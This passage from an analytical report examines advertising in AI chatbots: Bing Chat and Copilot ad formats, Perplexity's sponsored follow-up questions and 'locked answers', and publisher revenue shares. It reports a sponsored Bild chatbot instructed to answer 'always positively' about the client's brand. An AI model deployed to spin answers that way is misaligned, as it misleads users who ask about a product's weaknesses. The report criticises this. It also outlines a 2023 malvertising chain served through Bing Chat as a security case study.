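According to the February 2024 post, ads in Snapchat added 7.8% to mobile clicks and 12.5% to mobile conversions on a typical day for technology and telecoms companies. For financial companies, they added 3.9% and 10.1%. If the percentages in each pair refer to the same baseline, clicks from Snapchat led to conversions about 1.6 times as often as other mobile clicks for technology and telecoms companies, and about 2.6 times as often for financial companies.

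The evidence for this result, which would be impressive for an unfamiliar format, is thin. The data cover 1 July to 10 August 2023, less than six weeks of testing before the partnership became public. Microsoft did not say how many advertisers or conversions there were, or how it knew that the conversions were additional. Someone who opened a bank account after clicking an ad in Snapchat might have found the same bank through Bing anyway.

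In the same post, Microsoft announced a third partner, Facemoji, a phone keyboard app with an "Ask AI" function. Ads on Facemoji were available in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

#### Axel Springer's Hey_

The evidence about Axel Springer is harder to interpret. Its chatbot Hey_ ran on the website of the tabloid Bild, using OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud service. In September 2023 Microsoft described it as already using the API, and told advertisers that Bild's website received 16 to 17 million visits a day. That figure covers the whole site and doesn't show how many people used the chatbot.

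Seven months later, when announcing a wider partnership, Microsoft (2024) said that Axel Springer "will leverage" the API, as if it had not yet done so. The February post had called Snap the first partner to use the API and did not mention Axel Springer. Hey_ may have carried Microsoft's ads only briefly in 2023, or not at all. Neither company appears to have published an example of such an ad, so there is no basis for judging how Hey_ labelled any it carried.

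Axel Springer demonstrably sold its own advertising in Hey_. *HEY_BILD PARTNEREXPERINCE* (2024), a sales sheet from its advertising arm, Media Impact, offers one company exclusive sponsorship of a section of the chatbot. The section had a short introduction to a chosen topic, suggested opening questions, a direct link to the sponsor and ordinary display ads around the page. Suggested questions were part of a paid package in July 2024, four months before Perplexity began selling them, although the sheet does not indicate that the sponsor wrote them.

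A year later the company was also selling chatbot answers to advertisers. Media Impact's *wenn eure marke zur antwort wird* ("when your brand becomes the answer", 2025) offers two products. The cheaper one put banners around and within conversations on a suitable topic for €170,000. For €250,000 plus €10,000 in production costs, an advertiser got its own chatbot on Bild that gave information about the brand and recommended its products.

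Media Impact told advertisers that it taught this chatbot to answer in the client's interest and "always positively". The page identified the brand as the sender, which helps, but readers who ask about a product's weaknesses also need to be told that the chatbot's instructions rule out a negative answer.

### The fake Advanced IP Scanner

Bing Chat drew on the ordinary supply of search ads, so it also received deceptive ones. On 28 September 2023, the security company Malwarebytes published *Malicious ad served inside Bing’s AI chatbot*, which described an ad in a Bing Chat answer that led to malicious software. The ad imitated Advanced IP Scanner, a free program that network administrators use to list the devices on a network.

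Help Net Security's *Malicious ads creep into Bing Chat responses* reports that researchers typed "download advanced IP scanner" into Bing Chat, which replied that they could download the program "from their official website". When they moved the pointer over the link, a hover box opened, of the kind Bing Chat had used for ads since February. The upper link in the box was an ad with a small "Ad" label, and the lower one led to the real website.

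Anyone who chose the upper link went through several steps:

1. The link opened a filtering page, which checked the visitor's IP address, time zone and system settings for signs of a bot or a security researcher's test machine.
2. The page sent suspected researchers and bots to a harmless decoy. It sent everyone else to a copy of the Advanced IP Scanner website, whose address spelled the first word "advenced".
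3. The copy offered an installer containing three files. Two were harmless and the third was a disguised malicious script.
4. When the victim ran the installer, the script contacted an outside server, presumably to report the new victim and fetch more malicious software.

The researchers could not obtain that final piece of software, so nobody knows what it would have done. Toulas noted in *Bing Chat responses infiltrated by ads pushing malware* that similar campaigns usually install programs that steal information or give criminals remote control of a computer. Malwarebytes did not report any victims or estimate how often the ad had appeared.

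The attacker had broken into the advertising account of a legitimate Australian business and created two ads, one for Advanced IP Scanner and one imitating MyCase, a program that law firms use to manage their cases. The ads were aimed at network administrators and lawyers, whose computers would be valuable to a criminal because an administrator can often reach a whole company's systems and a lawyer holds confidential files. SiliconANGLE's *Scammers target Microsoft’s AI chatbot Bing Chat with malicious ads* (2023) wrongly describes the ads as the result of a search for an Australian business.

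Most of the scheme, including the hacked account, the filtering page and the misspelled address, would also have worked in ordinary search, where an ad could likewise sit above the official link with only a small label. Criminals were already buying search ads that imitated software downloads, and Help Net Security noted a sharp rise in such ads on Google that year. Malwarebytes pointed out that Bing Chat served some of the same ads as ordinary Bing.

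Unlike an ordinary results page, Bing Chat introduced the link with a sentence saying that it led to the official website. This was true of the link the model had cited, but Microsoft's ad software then placed a different link above it in the same box. A user who trusted the sentence and clicked on the first link would reach the fake site.

The label also appeared later than in ordinary search, since users couldn't see it until the box opened, when they were already about to click. Malwarebytes thought the label was easy to miss, and Toulas thought it was probably too weak. Toulas also argued that conversation makes links seem more authoritative than they are. That is plausible, but neither tested it on users.

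The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *Bing Chat Exploited to Distribute Malware and Bypass CAPTCHA Safeguards*. The entry's AI-generated explanation describes the malicious links as outputs of an AI system that directly led to harm. More accurately, the case was an advertising security failure that the chatbot's design made more dangerous. A better language model would not have prevented it, but Microsoft could have reduced the danger by checking the ad's destination more thoroughly, or by keeping ads out of boxes that users opened to reach a cited source.

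Malwarebytes reported the ad and several related ones to Microsoft. Checks on new advertisers would not have stopped this attacker, who was using a real business's account, and the filtering page could have shown the harmless decoy to Microsoft's automated checks. Microsoft's problem with bad ads extended far beyond its chatbot. In 2024, it removed or restricted over a billion ads across its network and suspended more than 475,000 accounts, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Ads trust and safety year review 2024*.

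## April to November 2024: Perplexity designs and launches sponsored questions

Microsoft could fill Bing Chat with ads that companies had already bought for ordinary search, but Perplexity had no advertisers, so it had to design a format and then find buyers for it. In April 2024 Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told Adweek that the company planned to sell places among the related questions it suggested with each answer. Goodwin reported in *Perplexity plans to sell ads* that the paid questions would join the organic ones "in the upcoming quarters".

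The plan seemed to conflict with Perplexity's earlier public statements. On its About page, the company said it was founded on the belief that search should be "free from the influence of advertising-driven models". In January its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had predicted the end of "sifting through SEO spam, sponsored links, and multiple sources". (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adjusting web pages so that they rank higher.) By April Srinivas was telling Wired that "ads are not evil", and Shevelenko told Adweek that advertising "was always part" of the plan. The statements are compatible if Perplexity objected only to ads that influence results, but few people who read the About page would have expected any ads.

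MediaPost's *Perplexity Working On AI Ad Model Based On 2 Principles* quotes an email in which Shevelenko ruled out showing ads before the answer and letting advertisers pay to bias it. Perplexity had not yet built an ad product at the time. In an interview for Digiday's *AI Briefing*, he also said that Perplexity would label the sponsored questions. Anyone who clicked on one would get "the exact same answer" as a person who had typed the question unprompted, so the advertiser would have no say over it.

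In May, Shevelenko told S&P Global Market Intelligence that someone researching handbags, for example, might see a related question about why Chanel has such an enduring appeal. Chanel would have paid to suggest the question, and Perplexity would answer it as usual. Chanel could benefit greatly without influencing the answer, because the question assumes the brand's appeal and even an accurate, independent answer would list reasons to admire it.

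Shevelenko did not expect these ads to produce immediate sales. He told Digiday that asking somebody a question was about "driving consideration", or getting people to think about a brand they may buy later. For that reason, he said, Perplexity would not compete directly with Google's search ads at first.

Perplexity's main evidence that people would notice the ads was that about 40% of queries involved a follow-up, but the company and the press defined this figure in different ways. In Goodwin's account, related questions made up 40% of queries. Shevelenko said that 40% of questions had a follow-up, which would include follow-ups that users typed themselves. In 2025 another Perplexity executive said that 40% of users clicked on related questions. Only clicks on the suggestions indicate how people might respond to a sponsored one. The 2025 figure also counts users rather than clicks, so someone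 who clicks once a month counts as much as someone who clicks every day.

### A share for publishers

Perplexity also wanted to use the ads to pay publishers, with whom it was on bad terms. In June 2024 Forbes accused it of plagiarising an article, and Wired reported that it was collecting text from websites whose owners had told automated programs not to visit. Forbes and Condé Nast, which owns Wired, sent legal letters. Perplexity had been preparing a revenue-sharing programme since the start of the year and meant to announce it in June. Albergotti (2024), in *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers*, reports that four or five publishers that had nearly signed decided to wait.

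The programme opened on 30 July with six partners: Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune, Entrepreneur, The Texas Tribune and Automattic, which owns WordPress.com. Tobitt (2024) explains in *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism* that Perplexity and the publishers would both earn money each time a sponsored question appeared. This suited the publishers better than payment per click would have, since they feared that chatbots would take clicks away from them.

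Shevelenko would not give the publishers' percentage. He told Digiday (*Perplexity's new rev-share publisher program is live*) that it was in double digits and that Perplexity counted it per source, so a publisher with two articles in an answer would earn double. He did not explain what happened when an answer drew on many partners. If the share were 25% per article, for example, four articles would use up the advertiser's whole payment, so Perplexity presumably capped the total or divided a fixed pool.

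Reports also differ on which answer earned a publisher its money:

- Nieman Lab's *AI search engine Perplexity launches revenue sharing with six news publishers* (2024) describes a payment when the publisher's work was a source for the answer above the sponsored question.
- MediaPost's *Perplexity Unveils Publisher Program, How It Will Sell Ads In Search* ties the payment to the answer that opened when a user clicked on the sponsored question.
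- At the launch in November, Perplexity's terms covered each page cited as a source where a sponsored question or other paid media appeared, and the user did not have to click.

The November terms match Nieman Lab's version. The difference matters because most people who see an ad don't click on it. Under the version in MediaPost's July article, Time would earn nothing from an answer built on its reporting unless the reader opened the sponsored question and the resulting answer also used Time's reporting.

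Shevelenko told Digiday that the first partners would benefit if the rate rose, and Albergotti reports that they would keep their rate if it fell for later members. Some could also sell Perplexity's ad space themselves and take a larger cut on every query where their clients' ads appeared, even if the answer used none of the partners' articles.

Perplexity at first planned to place the ads both in its ordinary answers and in Pages, a feature for turning search results into public articles. Albergotti's example is an article about making lasagna, where a food company might pay for the question "What are the top pasta brands". This question is a harder case than the Chanel one because it does not name the sponsor, so Perplexity would have to choose between the sponsor and its competitors in the answer.

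Forbes turned down the programme. Its spokesperson told Digiday that the offer "significantly undervalued both our journalism and the Forbes brand". Perplexity announced more than a dozen further partners in December, including The Independent, the Los Angeles Times and Adweek, which had broken the news of the ads in April.

### The pitch deck

In August 2024 the press obtained the slides that Perplexity was showing to advertisers. Perplexity's pitch deck offers several ways to buy space on or around an answer:

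- **Sponsored related question.** It would appear below the answer, and clicking on it would produce an answer "like an organic question". In one mock-up, Nike sponsors a question for a user who has asked about basketball shoes.
- **Sponsored media.** An image or video would appear beside the answer. The example is a video for Marriott Bonvoy, a hotel loyalty scheme, next to an answer about European holidays for families.
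- **Branded explanatory text.** Digiday's *Perplexity's pitch deck offers advertisers a new vision for AI search* places this above the list of related questions, both paid and unpaid.
- **Answer page takeover.** One advertiser would get all the ad space on the page.
- **Joint display ads.** Perplexity and the advertiser would appear together in ads on other companies' websites. A mock-up shows one on a page of The Wall Street Journal.

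None of these would come before the answer, so the formats were consistent with that part of Shevelenko's promise. The branded text was the riskiest for readers because prose between the answer and the suggested questions could easily look like the end of the answer. The branded text would need its own clear label.

The deck has a slide on "brand safety", the industry's term for keeping ads away from content that could embarrass the advertiser. Companies advertising in Bing Chat had complained in 2023 that they could not control this. Perplexity offered to let advertisers block terms, so that an airline, for example, could keep its ads off any question containing the word "crash". It also listed the page takeover as a safety feature because it kept competitors' ads off the page, although the organic answer could still recommend a competitor. The slide also offered "locked answers" to sponsored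 questions, which are harder to reconcile with Perplexity's promises than anything else in the deck.

Perplexity was looking for a few "charter partners" for the launch. Each could be the only advertiser in its category until the end of the year and would have an early say in how the ads developed. The deck lists 15 categories, from technology and travel to health and pharmaceuticals.

Perplexity's pitch to advertisers relied on its users' education and jobs. According to the deck, 82% of US users had an undergraduate degree, 65% worked in well-paid white-collar jobs and 30% held senior leadership positions. The last figure was based on self-reported job titles and included directors, owners and partners as well as top executives. Perplexity reported more than 230 million queries a month worldwide. Digiday mistook this for the US total, but the deck includes only a growth rate for the United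 States, an eightfold rise in a year.

Perplexity promised advertisers eight measures: how many queries fell into their category, how many of those qualified for an ad, total impressions, unique impressions, clicks on sponsored media, clicks on sponsored questions, clicks on links to their own website, and sample queries about their brand. This was more than Microsoft offered at its own launch, when advertisers could not separate chat from ordinary search. None of the measures counted purchases, and Digiday noted that Perplexity named no outside company to check the numbers.

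#### A price above $50

The deck contains no prices. A source inside Perplexity told Digiday that the company was aiming for CPMs "north of $50", and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, possibly the same person, also gave CNBC a figure above $50. CNBC compared this with typical CPMs of about $2.50 for desktop display ads and $11.10 for mobile video, citing the marketing firm Semrush. On those figures, Perplexity wanted about 20 times the typical price of a desktop display ad.

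Banners are a rather harsh comparison, because a person who has just asked about mattresses is worth more to a mattress shop than someone reading the news. In ordinary search, a shop that pays $2.50 a click and gets clicks on 2% of showings also spends $50 per 1,000 showings. But a click on a search ad takes the customer to the shop's website, while a click on a sponsored question opens another Perplexity answer, and the customer has to click again to leave.

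If 2% of people click on the sponsored question and 10% of those go on to the advertiser's site, then of 1,000 people who see the question, 20 open the answer and two visit the site, at a cost of $25 per visit. These percentages are invented, but any format with an extra step loses people at that step. The price made sense only for an advertiser that valued the question and answer even without a visit to its site, and buyers objected to it in 2025.

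At the same $50 CPM, each showing brings in 5 cents. A publisher with one cited article and a 10% share would get half a cent, and would need 200,000 such showings to earn $1,000. If each of Perplexity's 230 million monthly queries had carried one ad at this price, revenue would have been $11.5 million a month before the publishers' share. The real total must have been far smaller, because Perplexity began with one country and a handful of advertisers.

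### The launch of 12 November

Perplexity announced on 12 November 2024 that users in the United States would start seeing ads that week. Goodwin's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* lists the first partners as the job site Indeed, the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, and the agencies Universal McCann and PMG. The launch coverage does not name the agencies' clients. Universal McCann had also signed up for Perplexity's enterprise version by April. The Financial Times had reported in September that Perplexity was in talks with Nike and Marriott, which both appeared in the deck's mock-ups, but neither was among the named partners.

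Perplexity called the ads an experiment whose format might change. MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands* reports that each question would carry the label "sponsored" and that Perplexity's own technology would answer it. Brands would pay an undisclosed fee per 1,000 views but would not write or edit the answers.

The company also said that it had no plans to share users' personal information with advertisers. In the deck, Perplexity had listed "additional data to improve ad personalization and relevance" among its future plans. The two statements do not conflict, because a company can personalise ads for its users without sharing their data, but users who cared about privacy may have thought the first also ruled out using their information to choose ads.

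Perplexity said it was introducing ads to help pay publishers. It wrote that "subscriptions alone do not generate enough revenue" to sustain the sharing programme. In *Perplexity to introduce sneaky ads alongside its AI answers*, Tarantola quotes the company as saying that advertising was "the best way to ensure a steady and scalable revenue stream".

This was at most part of the reason. Shevelenko had told Tobitt in July that advertising was Perplexity's "big business model", and had told Digiday that it was meant to become the company's main source of revenue. Most users paid nothing, so Perplexity needed to earn money from them whether or not it owed publishers a share. The claim about subscriptions also became less convincing nine months later, when Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription with 80% of the revenue going to publishers, as described in Axios' *Perplexity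 says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Perplexity kept the older programme, which shared ad revenue, running alongside it.

Perplexity also presented sponsored questions as an alternative to brands trying to influence its answers. Companies were keen to know how they appeared in AI answers, and Perplexity wanted to avoid a repeat of the SEO industry, so it preferred to offer them "a transparent way to advertise". This argument is reasonable but limited, because a company that buys a sponsored question can still try to manipulate the organic answers, and can probably afford to do both.

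Reporters were more concerned about Perplexity than about the ad format. Tarantola wondered whether advertisers would overlook the copyright lawsuits and legal letters. The Decoder complained in *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* that Perplexity avoided questions about how often its answers were wrong and whether it kept track. Accuracy matters to advertisers too, because they don't write the answers to their sponsored questions and rely on Perplexity to get the facts right.

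### From ice cream to Whole Foods

The launch example was "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" (Maginative's *Perplexity Begins Experimenting With Ads* has LinkedIn in place of Indeed, probably by mistake, since Indeed was the advertiser.) A better-documented case comes from AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity's Nascent But Growing Ads Business*, which describes an ad that was running in spring 2025. Together with the terms of the launch, it shows how a sponsored question worked:

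1. A user asked, "What is the best ice cream?" Perplexity searched the web and wrote an answer. Taz Patel, its head of advertising, said that ads did not influence this answer in any way.
2. Perplexity decided whether to show an ad. Patel called relevance the most important factor and said that bids and budgets did not drive the choice.
3. At the bottom of the page, under the heading "People also ask", Perplexity listed related questions. It sometimes set aside the first place for a sponsor. Here the sponsored question was "Does Whole Foods Market carry freshly made desserts, cookies, and sweets?"
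4. Perplexity counted an impression and charged for it. Any partner publisher cited on the page earned its share, even if the user did nothing more.
5. If the user clicked, Perplexity treated the sponsored question as a new query and answered it. The answer described the desserts on sale at Whole Foods and drew on Reddit, a discussion site.
6. From there the user could follow a link to the advertiser's website, if the answer offered one, or ask something else.

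The label on the question addressed the FTC's concern about "misleading door openers", but it is less clear whether the answer was labelled too. Goodwin and MediaPost mention a label only on the question, while Tarantola writes that Perplexity would label sponsored answers. Someone who clicked the question knew where it had come from, but a colleague who received a link to the answer might not.

#### Beside the answer or below it

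Sources disagree about where the questions appeared. They were beside the answer according to Goodwin, MediaPost and Maginative, but below it according to the deck, Nieman Lab and CNBC's report on the deck. AdExchanger also found the Whole Foods question below the answer. Accounts still differed after Perplexity had given up advertising. Semafor's *AI ads debate is more about culture war than business decision* described the ads as "alongside" the responses, while Jacobs, in *Perplexity walks away from ads to differentiate from OpenAI and Google*, described them as "beneath".

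The likely cause is a sentence in Perplexity's announcement, which promised "sponsored follow-up questions and paid media positioned to the side of an answer". A quick reader could take this to mean that both appeared at the side. In the deck, only the paid media went there and the questions went below the answer, which fits what AdExchanger saw. Perplexity may have tried the questions in both positions during the experiment, but there is better evidence for below the answer.

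#### Who wrote the questions

At launch, Perplexity made a promise about the answers but did not say who worded the questions. In May 2024 Shevelenko had said that "we could have a brand suggest a question", which sounds as if the advertiser would choose it. But a year later, according to The Keyword's *Perplexity tests 'sponsored follow-up question' ads*, the company told Business Insider that its own system generated the questions and that advertisers did not supply the text or phrasing.

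Perplexity may have changed its method between the two statements, or both may describe the same process. For example, an advertiser could name a product or theme, the system could produce several questions, and the advertiser could accept or refuse them. Perplexity has not published the procedure. Whether the advertiser or the system wrote it, a question about freshly made desserts at Whole Foods benefits Whole Foods. The system would probably not offer a paying advertiser a question such as "Why is Whole Foods so expensive?"

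### Locked answers and the promise of independence

Perplexity's model writes each answer afresh, so two people who ask the same question can get somewhat different replies. Perplexity wrote in the deck that answers to sponsored questions, and everything around them, "are approved ahead of time, and can be locked", which would give the advertiser "comfort in how your brand will be portrayed". A locked answer would be written before the user clicked, and everyone who clicked would see the same text.

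The sentence does not specify who approves the answers. Campaign Asia took it to be the brands. According to PYMNTS's *AI Firm Perplexity Reportedly Plans New Advertising Model*, the Financial Times, which had seen internal company correspondence, reported in September that brands would bid for a sponsored question with an AI-generated answer "approved by the advertiser". MediaPost's *Perplexity In Talks With Brands To Change AI Search Advertising* repeats that report and so is not independent support. Perplexity's own staff may have been meant to approve the answers, but that would reassure advertisers much less than approving the answers themselves.

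Two months after that report, Perplexity promised that brands would not write or edit the answers. Both statements can be true if Perplexity's model drafts an answer, the advertiser approves or rejects it, and the model writes another after a rejection. The advertiser would then influence what people see without writing or editing it.

Suppose, for example, that a phone has a weak battery, and that 40% of the drafts Perplexity's model writes about it don't mention this. A user who types the question has a 40% chance of getting an answer that omits the drawback. The phone's maker can look at up to three drafts and stops at the first that omits it. The chance that all three mention it is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the maker has about a 78% chance of getting an answer that doesn't.

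| Drafts the sponsor may see | Chance of one that omits the drawback |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the drafts vary independently. A veto achieves much less if the model mentions the battery nearly every time. If 10% of drafts leave it out, three attempts produce such a draft only 27% of the time. But the table also assumes that the sponsor has to accept the last draft if all of them mention the battery. If the sponsor may withdraw the question instead, users will never see a sponsored answer that mentions the battery.

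Locking also breaks Shevelenko's earlier promise of "the exact same answer" as for an organic question, at least if taken literally. Someone who typed the phone question would get a fresh answer from the current web, while someone who clicked on the sponsored version would get the stored draft. If the maker recalled the phone the following week, the organic answer would probably mention the recall, but the stored one would not until somebody updated it.

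Still, advertisers had decent reasons to want some check on the answers. Bing Chat's Honda answer had shown that a chatbot could get basic product facts wrong, and a drug company could face legal trouble over a false claim about a medicine in an answer it had sponsored. A fixed text is also easier to check for errors than one that changes with every click. Perplexity could have addressed these concerns by letting advertisers object only to factual mistakes and having its own staff decide. The sponsor of "What are the top pasta brands" could then have objected to a wrong price, but not to an answer that ranked a competitor first.

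It is unknown whether Perplexity ever locked an answer after the launch. Neither the launch reports nor Patel's remarks to AdExchanger mention it, and there is no public example of a sponsored answer that stayed the same over time. The Whole Foods answer is weak evidence that the brand did not closely control the text. A grocery chain would probably rather be described using its own website than comments on Reddit, but Whole Foods could have approved that text too. Patel said that advertising did not influence the response, but that assurance concerned the answer to the user's own question.

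### Selling the next question

Perplexity departed most from ordinary search by giving sponsors control over what people ask, which a sponsor can use without controlling the answer. Search engines have long suggested queries to users, but Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) point out in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* that the policies of most of the popular ones forbid considering advertisers' bids or ad revenue when choosing the suggestions. They mention an exception, a Google product for publishers' websites that can use expected revenue to help decide which suggested searches appear. They cite Perplexity's experiment as an example of the new practice of sponsoring suggested questions. All three work at Google Research, and one also works at Purdue University.

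Their paper is a mathematical study of how a company might auction such suggestions. In its main example, a user asks about running shoes without saying what kind. One advertiser sells trail shoes for experienced runners and another sells road shoes for beginners. The user is equally likely to be a trail or road runner, and equally likely to be experienced or a beginner. A sale is worth $50 to the trail brand and $30 to the road brand, and the chance of a sale depends on the type of runner.

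If the company shows an ad straight away, the trail brand's ad is the better choice, with an expected value of $15. If it first suggests "I am looking for trail running shoes", a click shows that the user runs on trails, and the trail brand's ad is then worth $30. If the user doesn't click, they run on roads, and the road brand's ad is worth $18. The average is $24, so the suggestion adds $9 by revealing what the user wants. A narrower suggestion, "I am an experienced trail runner", raises the average only to $20.25, because few people click on it.

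The authors then compare two ways of selling a suggestion and the ad that follows it. The first sells both in a single auction. The second auctions the suggestion first and the ad afterwards, which is simpler to build, but the authors prove that its result can be worse than the single auction's by any factor. Perplexity's system was much simpler than either, because it charged advertisers per 1,000 showings and had no separate ad to sell after the click.

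This model counts only value to advertisers. Users benefit when a revealing question leads to a more suitable ad, but a better shoe from a company that does not advertise adds nothing to the total. The model also assumes that what the user wants is fixed before the suggestion appears, so a suggestion can only reveal it. Perplexity, however, was selling advertisers the power to change what users wanted. The person who asked about the best ice cream had not mentioned Whole Foods, and Shevelenko had described the purpose of the format as getting people to consider a brand.

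The paper says that letting advertisers steer a conversation "should be done with utmost care", and that company policies and regulation may limit it. Users can see from a "sponsored" label that somebody paid for a question, but not which question would otherwise have been listed first, perhaps one about the ingredients or price of the ice cream they had asked about.

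## October 2024 to March 2025: Microsoft moves ads below Copilot's answers

On 2 October 2024, six weeks before Perplexity launched its sponsored questions, Microsoft announced a new arrangement for the ads in Copilot. It was giving the whole chatbot a simpler layout at the time and had begun to call it an "AI companion". According to Microsoft Advertising's *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI* (2024), the ads would change in four ways:

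- They would appear in a separate block below the organic answer.
- They would carry fewer annotations and extensions, which are extras such as star ratings, phone numbers and additional links.
- Microsoft would choose them by considering the whole conversation in the current session, not just the last prompt.
- Copilot would introduce them with a short passage that Microsoft called "ad voice".

Bing Chat had already shown rows of products below its answers in 2023, but it had also put ads in hover boxes and in places where a citation would normally go, so readers could mistake an advertiser for a source. The new design put all the ads in one block under the answer, which made that mistake much harder to make. Microsoft wrote that this design "delineates organic and sponsored conversations better", which implies that the old one had not separated them well enough.

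Although the separate block would not have kept the fake Advanced IP Scanner ad of 2023 out of Copilot, it would have made the ad less dangerous, because the criminals' link could not have appeared directly above the real one in the same box.

Microsoft planned to start with the Copilot website in October and move on to the phone apps, Bing and the Edge browser. A footnote in Microsoft Advertising's *Captivating and relevant* refers to a "November 2024 Relaunch", so the change probably reached many users later than announced. By 5 March 2025 the new ads were running in all English-, French- and German-speaking markets, with Spanish and Japanese due that month, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Transforming the future of audience engagement* (2025).

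In October 2025, a user photographed ads with very large images alongside Copilot's answers in Bing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Tests Large Images In Bing Search Copilot Ads* (2025) described the ads, but its reporter could not reproduce them, so this was probably a limited test. The large images fit earlier advice to advertisers from Nicole Schumacher, a senior director of product marketing, in Microsoft Advertising's *How generative AI is reshaping search* (2025). She recommended formats with pictures because they stand out more in Copilot, which shows fewer ads than a page of search results.

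### Choosing ads from the whole conversation

An ad can match the words of a prompt but have little to do with what the user wants. Windows Report's *Microsoft Copilot is casually displaying ads when answering users' prompts* describes an answer, under the older design, that was about half ads, including some for three pairs of sneakers. Another user, who hadn't suggested wanting to buy anything, asked about the health benefits of soy foods and how to play tennis, and got ads for soy foods and tennis books.

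Microsoft illustrated the new design with a list of five scuba diving trips in Alexandria, Egypt. An invented conversation on the same subject shows what the change in method could do. A user says their family is going to Alexandria in October and asks what to see there. The user then mentions having a diving certificate and asks whether any of the city's ruins are underwater. The user's next message is "How cold will the water be?"

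The last prompt doesn't mention a place, a month or diving. If Microsoft's software used only that prompt, it might pick an ad for water coolers or swimming pool heaters, or find nothing suitable. With the whole conversation, it could pick an ad for a diving trip in Alexandria or a shop that sells wetsuits. The second prompt alone would have been enough to find the diving trip. The new method therefore helps most with short follow-up questions, which are common in a chat and rare in ordinary search.

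Using earlier prompts to choose ads can also produce irrelevant ads. If the user next asks for help with a job application, most of the conversation will still be about Egypt, but a diving ad under a cover letter would be out of place. Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how its software weights earlier prompts.

Microsoft described the method differently on its help page for the version of the Copilot app released in August 2026, which distinguishes generic ads from personalised ones. Microsoft selects generic ads based on "the most recent content of your current conversation". Personalised ads may also draw on past chats, details Copilot has saved about the user and data from other Microsoft products. In the Alexandria example, a generic ad could still be for a diving trip if "most recent content" covers the last few prompts, but probably not if it means only the last one. A personalised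 ad could reflect a holiday the user had discussed months earlier.

Users can turn off personalisation, but they will still see generic ads. Microsoft does not show personalised ads to users under 18.

### Ad voice

With ad voice, a user sees the parts of a response in this order:

1. Copilot gives its organic answer to the question.
2. If Microsoft's software has found a sufficiently relevant ad, Copilot adds a short passage that refers back to the answer and explains how the coming ads relate to the conversation.
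3. The ad block follows. Star-Telegram's *Inside Microsoft's Copilot search ads*, an article from February 2026 by the marketing firm WebFX, gives its labels as "Microsoft Advertising" and "Sponsored".

Microsoft did not quote a sample passage in the text of its announcement, and the screenshot it sent to the press had a low resolution, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising New Ad Experience, Diagnostics & Performance Snapshot* (2024) noted. As an invented example, the passage for the Alexandria conversation might read, "Since you're planning to dive, here are some trips you can book."

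Schumacher said Microsoft's ad voice "creates a clear separation" between paid and unpaid content and explains why the ad is relevant. Readers of the Honda answer in 2023 saw the word "Ad" but could not tell what it referred to or why it was there. A sentence marking the end of the answer and explaining the ads would have cleared up much of the confusion.

The objection is that the same assistant gives the user advice and then introduces the advertiser. Microsoft tells users in its Copilot privacy FAQ that using the chatbot can feel like "a natural conversation with a colleague or friend", but reminds them that it is a tool without opinions of its own. Users who feel they are talking to a colleague or friend may take the introduction as a recommendation.

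Microsoft's own description partly supports the objection. In October 2024 it wrote that ad voice would make the advertisers' message "more inviting and natural to the conversation". This conflicts with the aim of separating ads from answers, because a natural transition makes the divide between them harder to notice.

A chatbot can also separate an ad from its answer without introducing it. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* shows an OpenAI demonstration in which an ad for a meal kit service appears under cooking suggestions, set off by a line and the word "Sponsored". The article places this at the "obvious" end of a scale that runs to commercial content embedded in the answer. Copilot's ad block is also near the "obvious" end, but slightly closer to embedded content because Copilot introduces the ad.

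How Copilot words its introduction to the ads matters more than the general arguments. It would separate the ads from its answer by writing "The following companies have paid to advertise diving trips", but it would endorse them by writing "These trips would be perfect for your family". Microsoft did not publish rules for this wording when it announced the feature.

It is also unclear whether the label covers the introductory passage. Microsoft wrote that the passage appears before the ad block, but WebFX describes it as part of the block. If the label is above the passage, readers know from the start that they have reached the advertising, whereas if it is below, they read the passage as part of Copilot's advice and learn only afterwards that it led to an ad. The FTC's principle on "misleading door openers" favours putting the label first.

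Even people who write about search advertising professionally could mistake who the passage introducing an ad came from. Goodwin's *Microsoft is about to change how Copilot ads appear and trigger* describes it as a transitional message "from the advertiser". Microsoft had written that Copilot would introduce the message from advertisers, so the passage comes from Copilot. This is only slight evidence that users would be confused, because Goodwin was working from an announcement rather than an ad on screen.

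In a letter published in January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) warned seven chief executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, that companies may disguise ads within chatbot conversations, which can be particularly manipulative for children and teenagers. The letter followed OpenAI's announcement that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Copilot's labelled block under the answer is not disguised in this way, so the warning applies mainly to the introduction to the ad.

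Ad voice could also make a fraudulent ad more convincing. In the 2023 case, Bing Chat's sentence about an "official website" described the real link, and the false one appeared above it by accident. Ad voice describes the ads themselves, so if a criminal's ad got past Microsoft's checks, Copilot would explain to the user why it was relevant.

### Showroom ads, dynamic filters and brand agents

The ads in the new block still came from existing search campaigns. Schumacher said Microsoft used text ads, multimedia ads and ads built from sellers' product lists. On 5 March 2025, Microsoft announced two ad formats it had designed for Copilot, Showroom ads and dynamic filters, along with a plan for AI agents that would represent brands.

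#### Showroom ads

A Showroom ad is meant to resemble a visit to a car dealer or a shop where the customer can ask questions. When a user asks Copilot about a particular product and seems to want to buy it, Copilot may invite them into the showroom. EMARKETER's *Microsoft Copilot launches AI-powered ad features to vie for ad dollars* describes a split screen, with the brand on one side and Copilot on the other to answer further questions.

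Microsoft demonstrated the format with the Mercedes-Maybach, a luxury car. PPC News Feed describes a promotional page with pictures of the wheel, seats, dashboard and grille, and a chat panel on the right. The page changes to suit the conversation. In an example from MediaPost's *Microsoft Shared Results From Mercedes-Benz Showroom Ads Pilot*, it changes when a user says the car looks much like the one they already own and asks what makes it different. Microsoft acknowledged that the format would not work for every product and gave toothpaste as an example.

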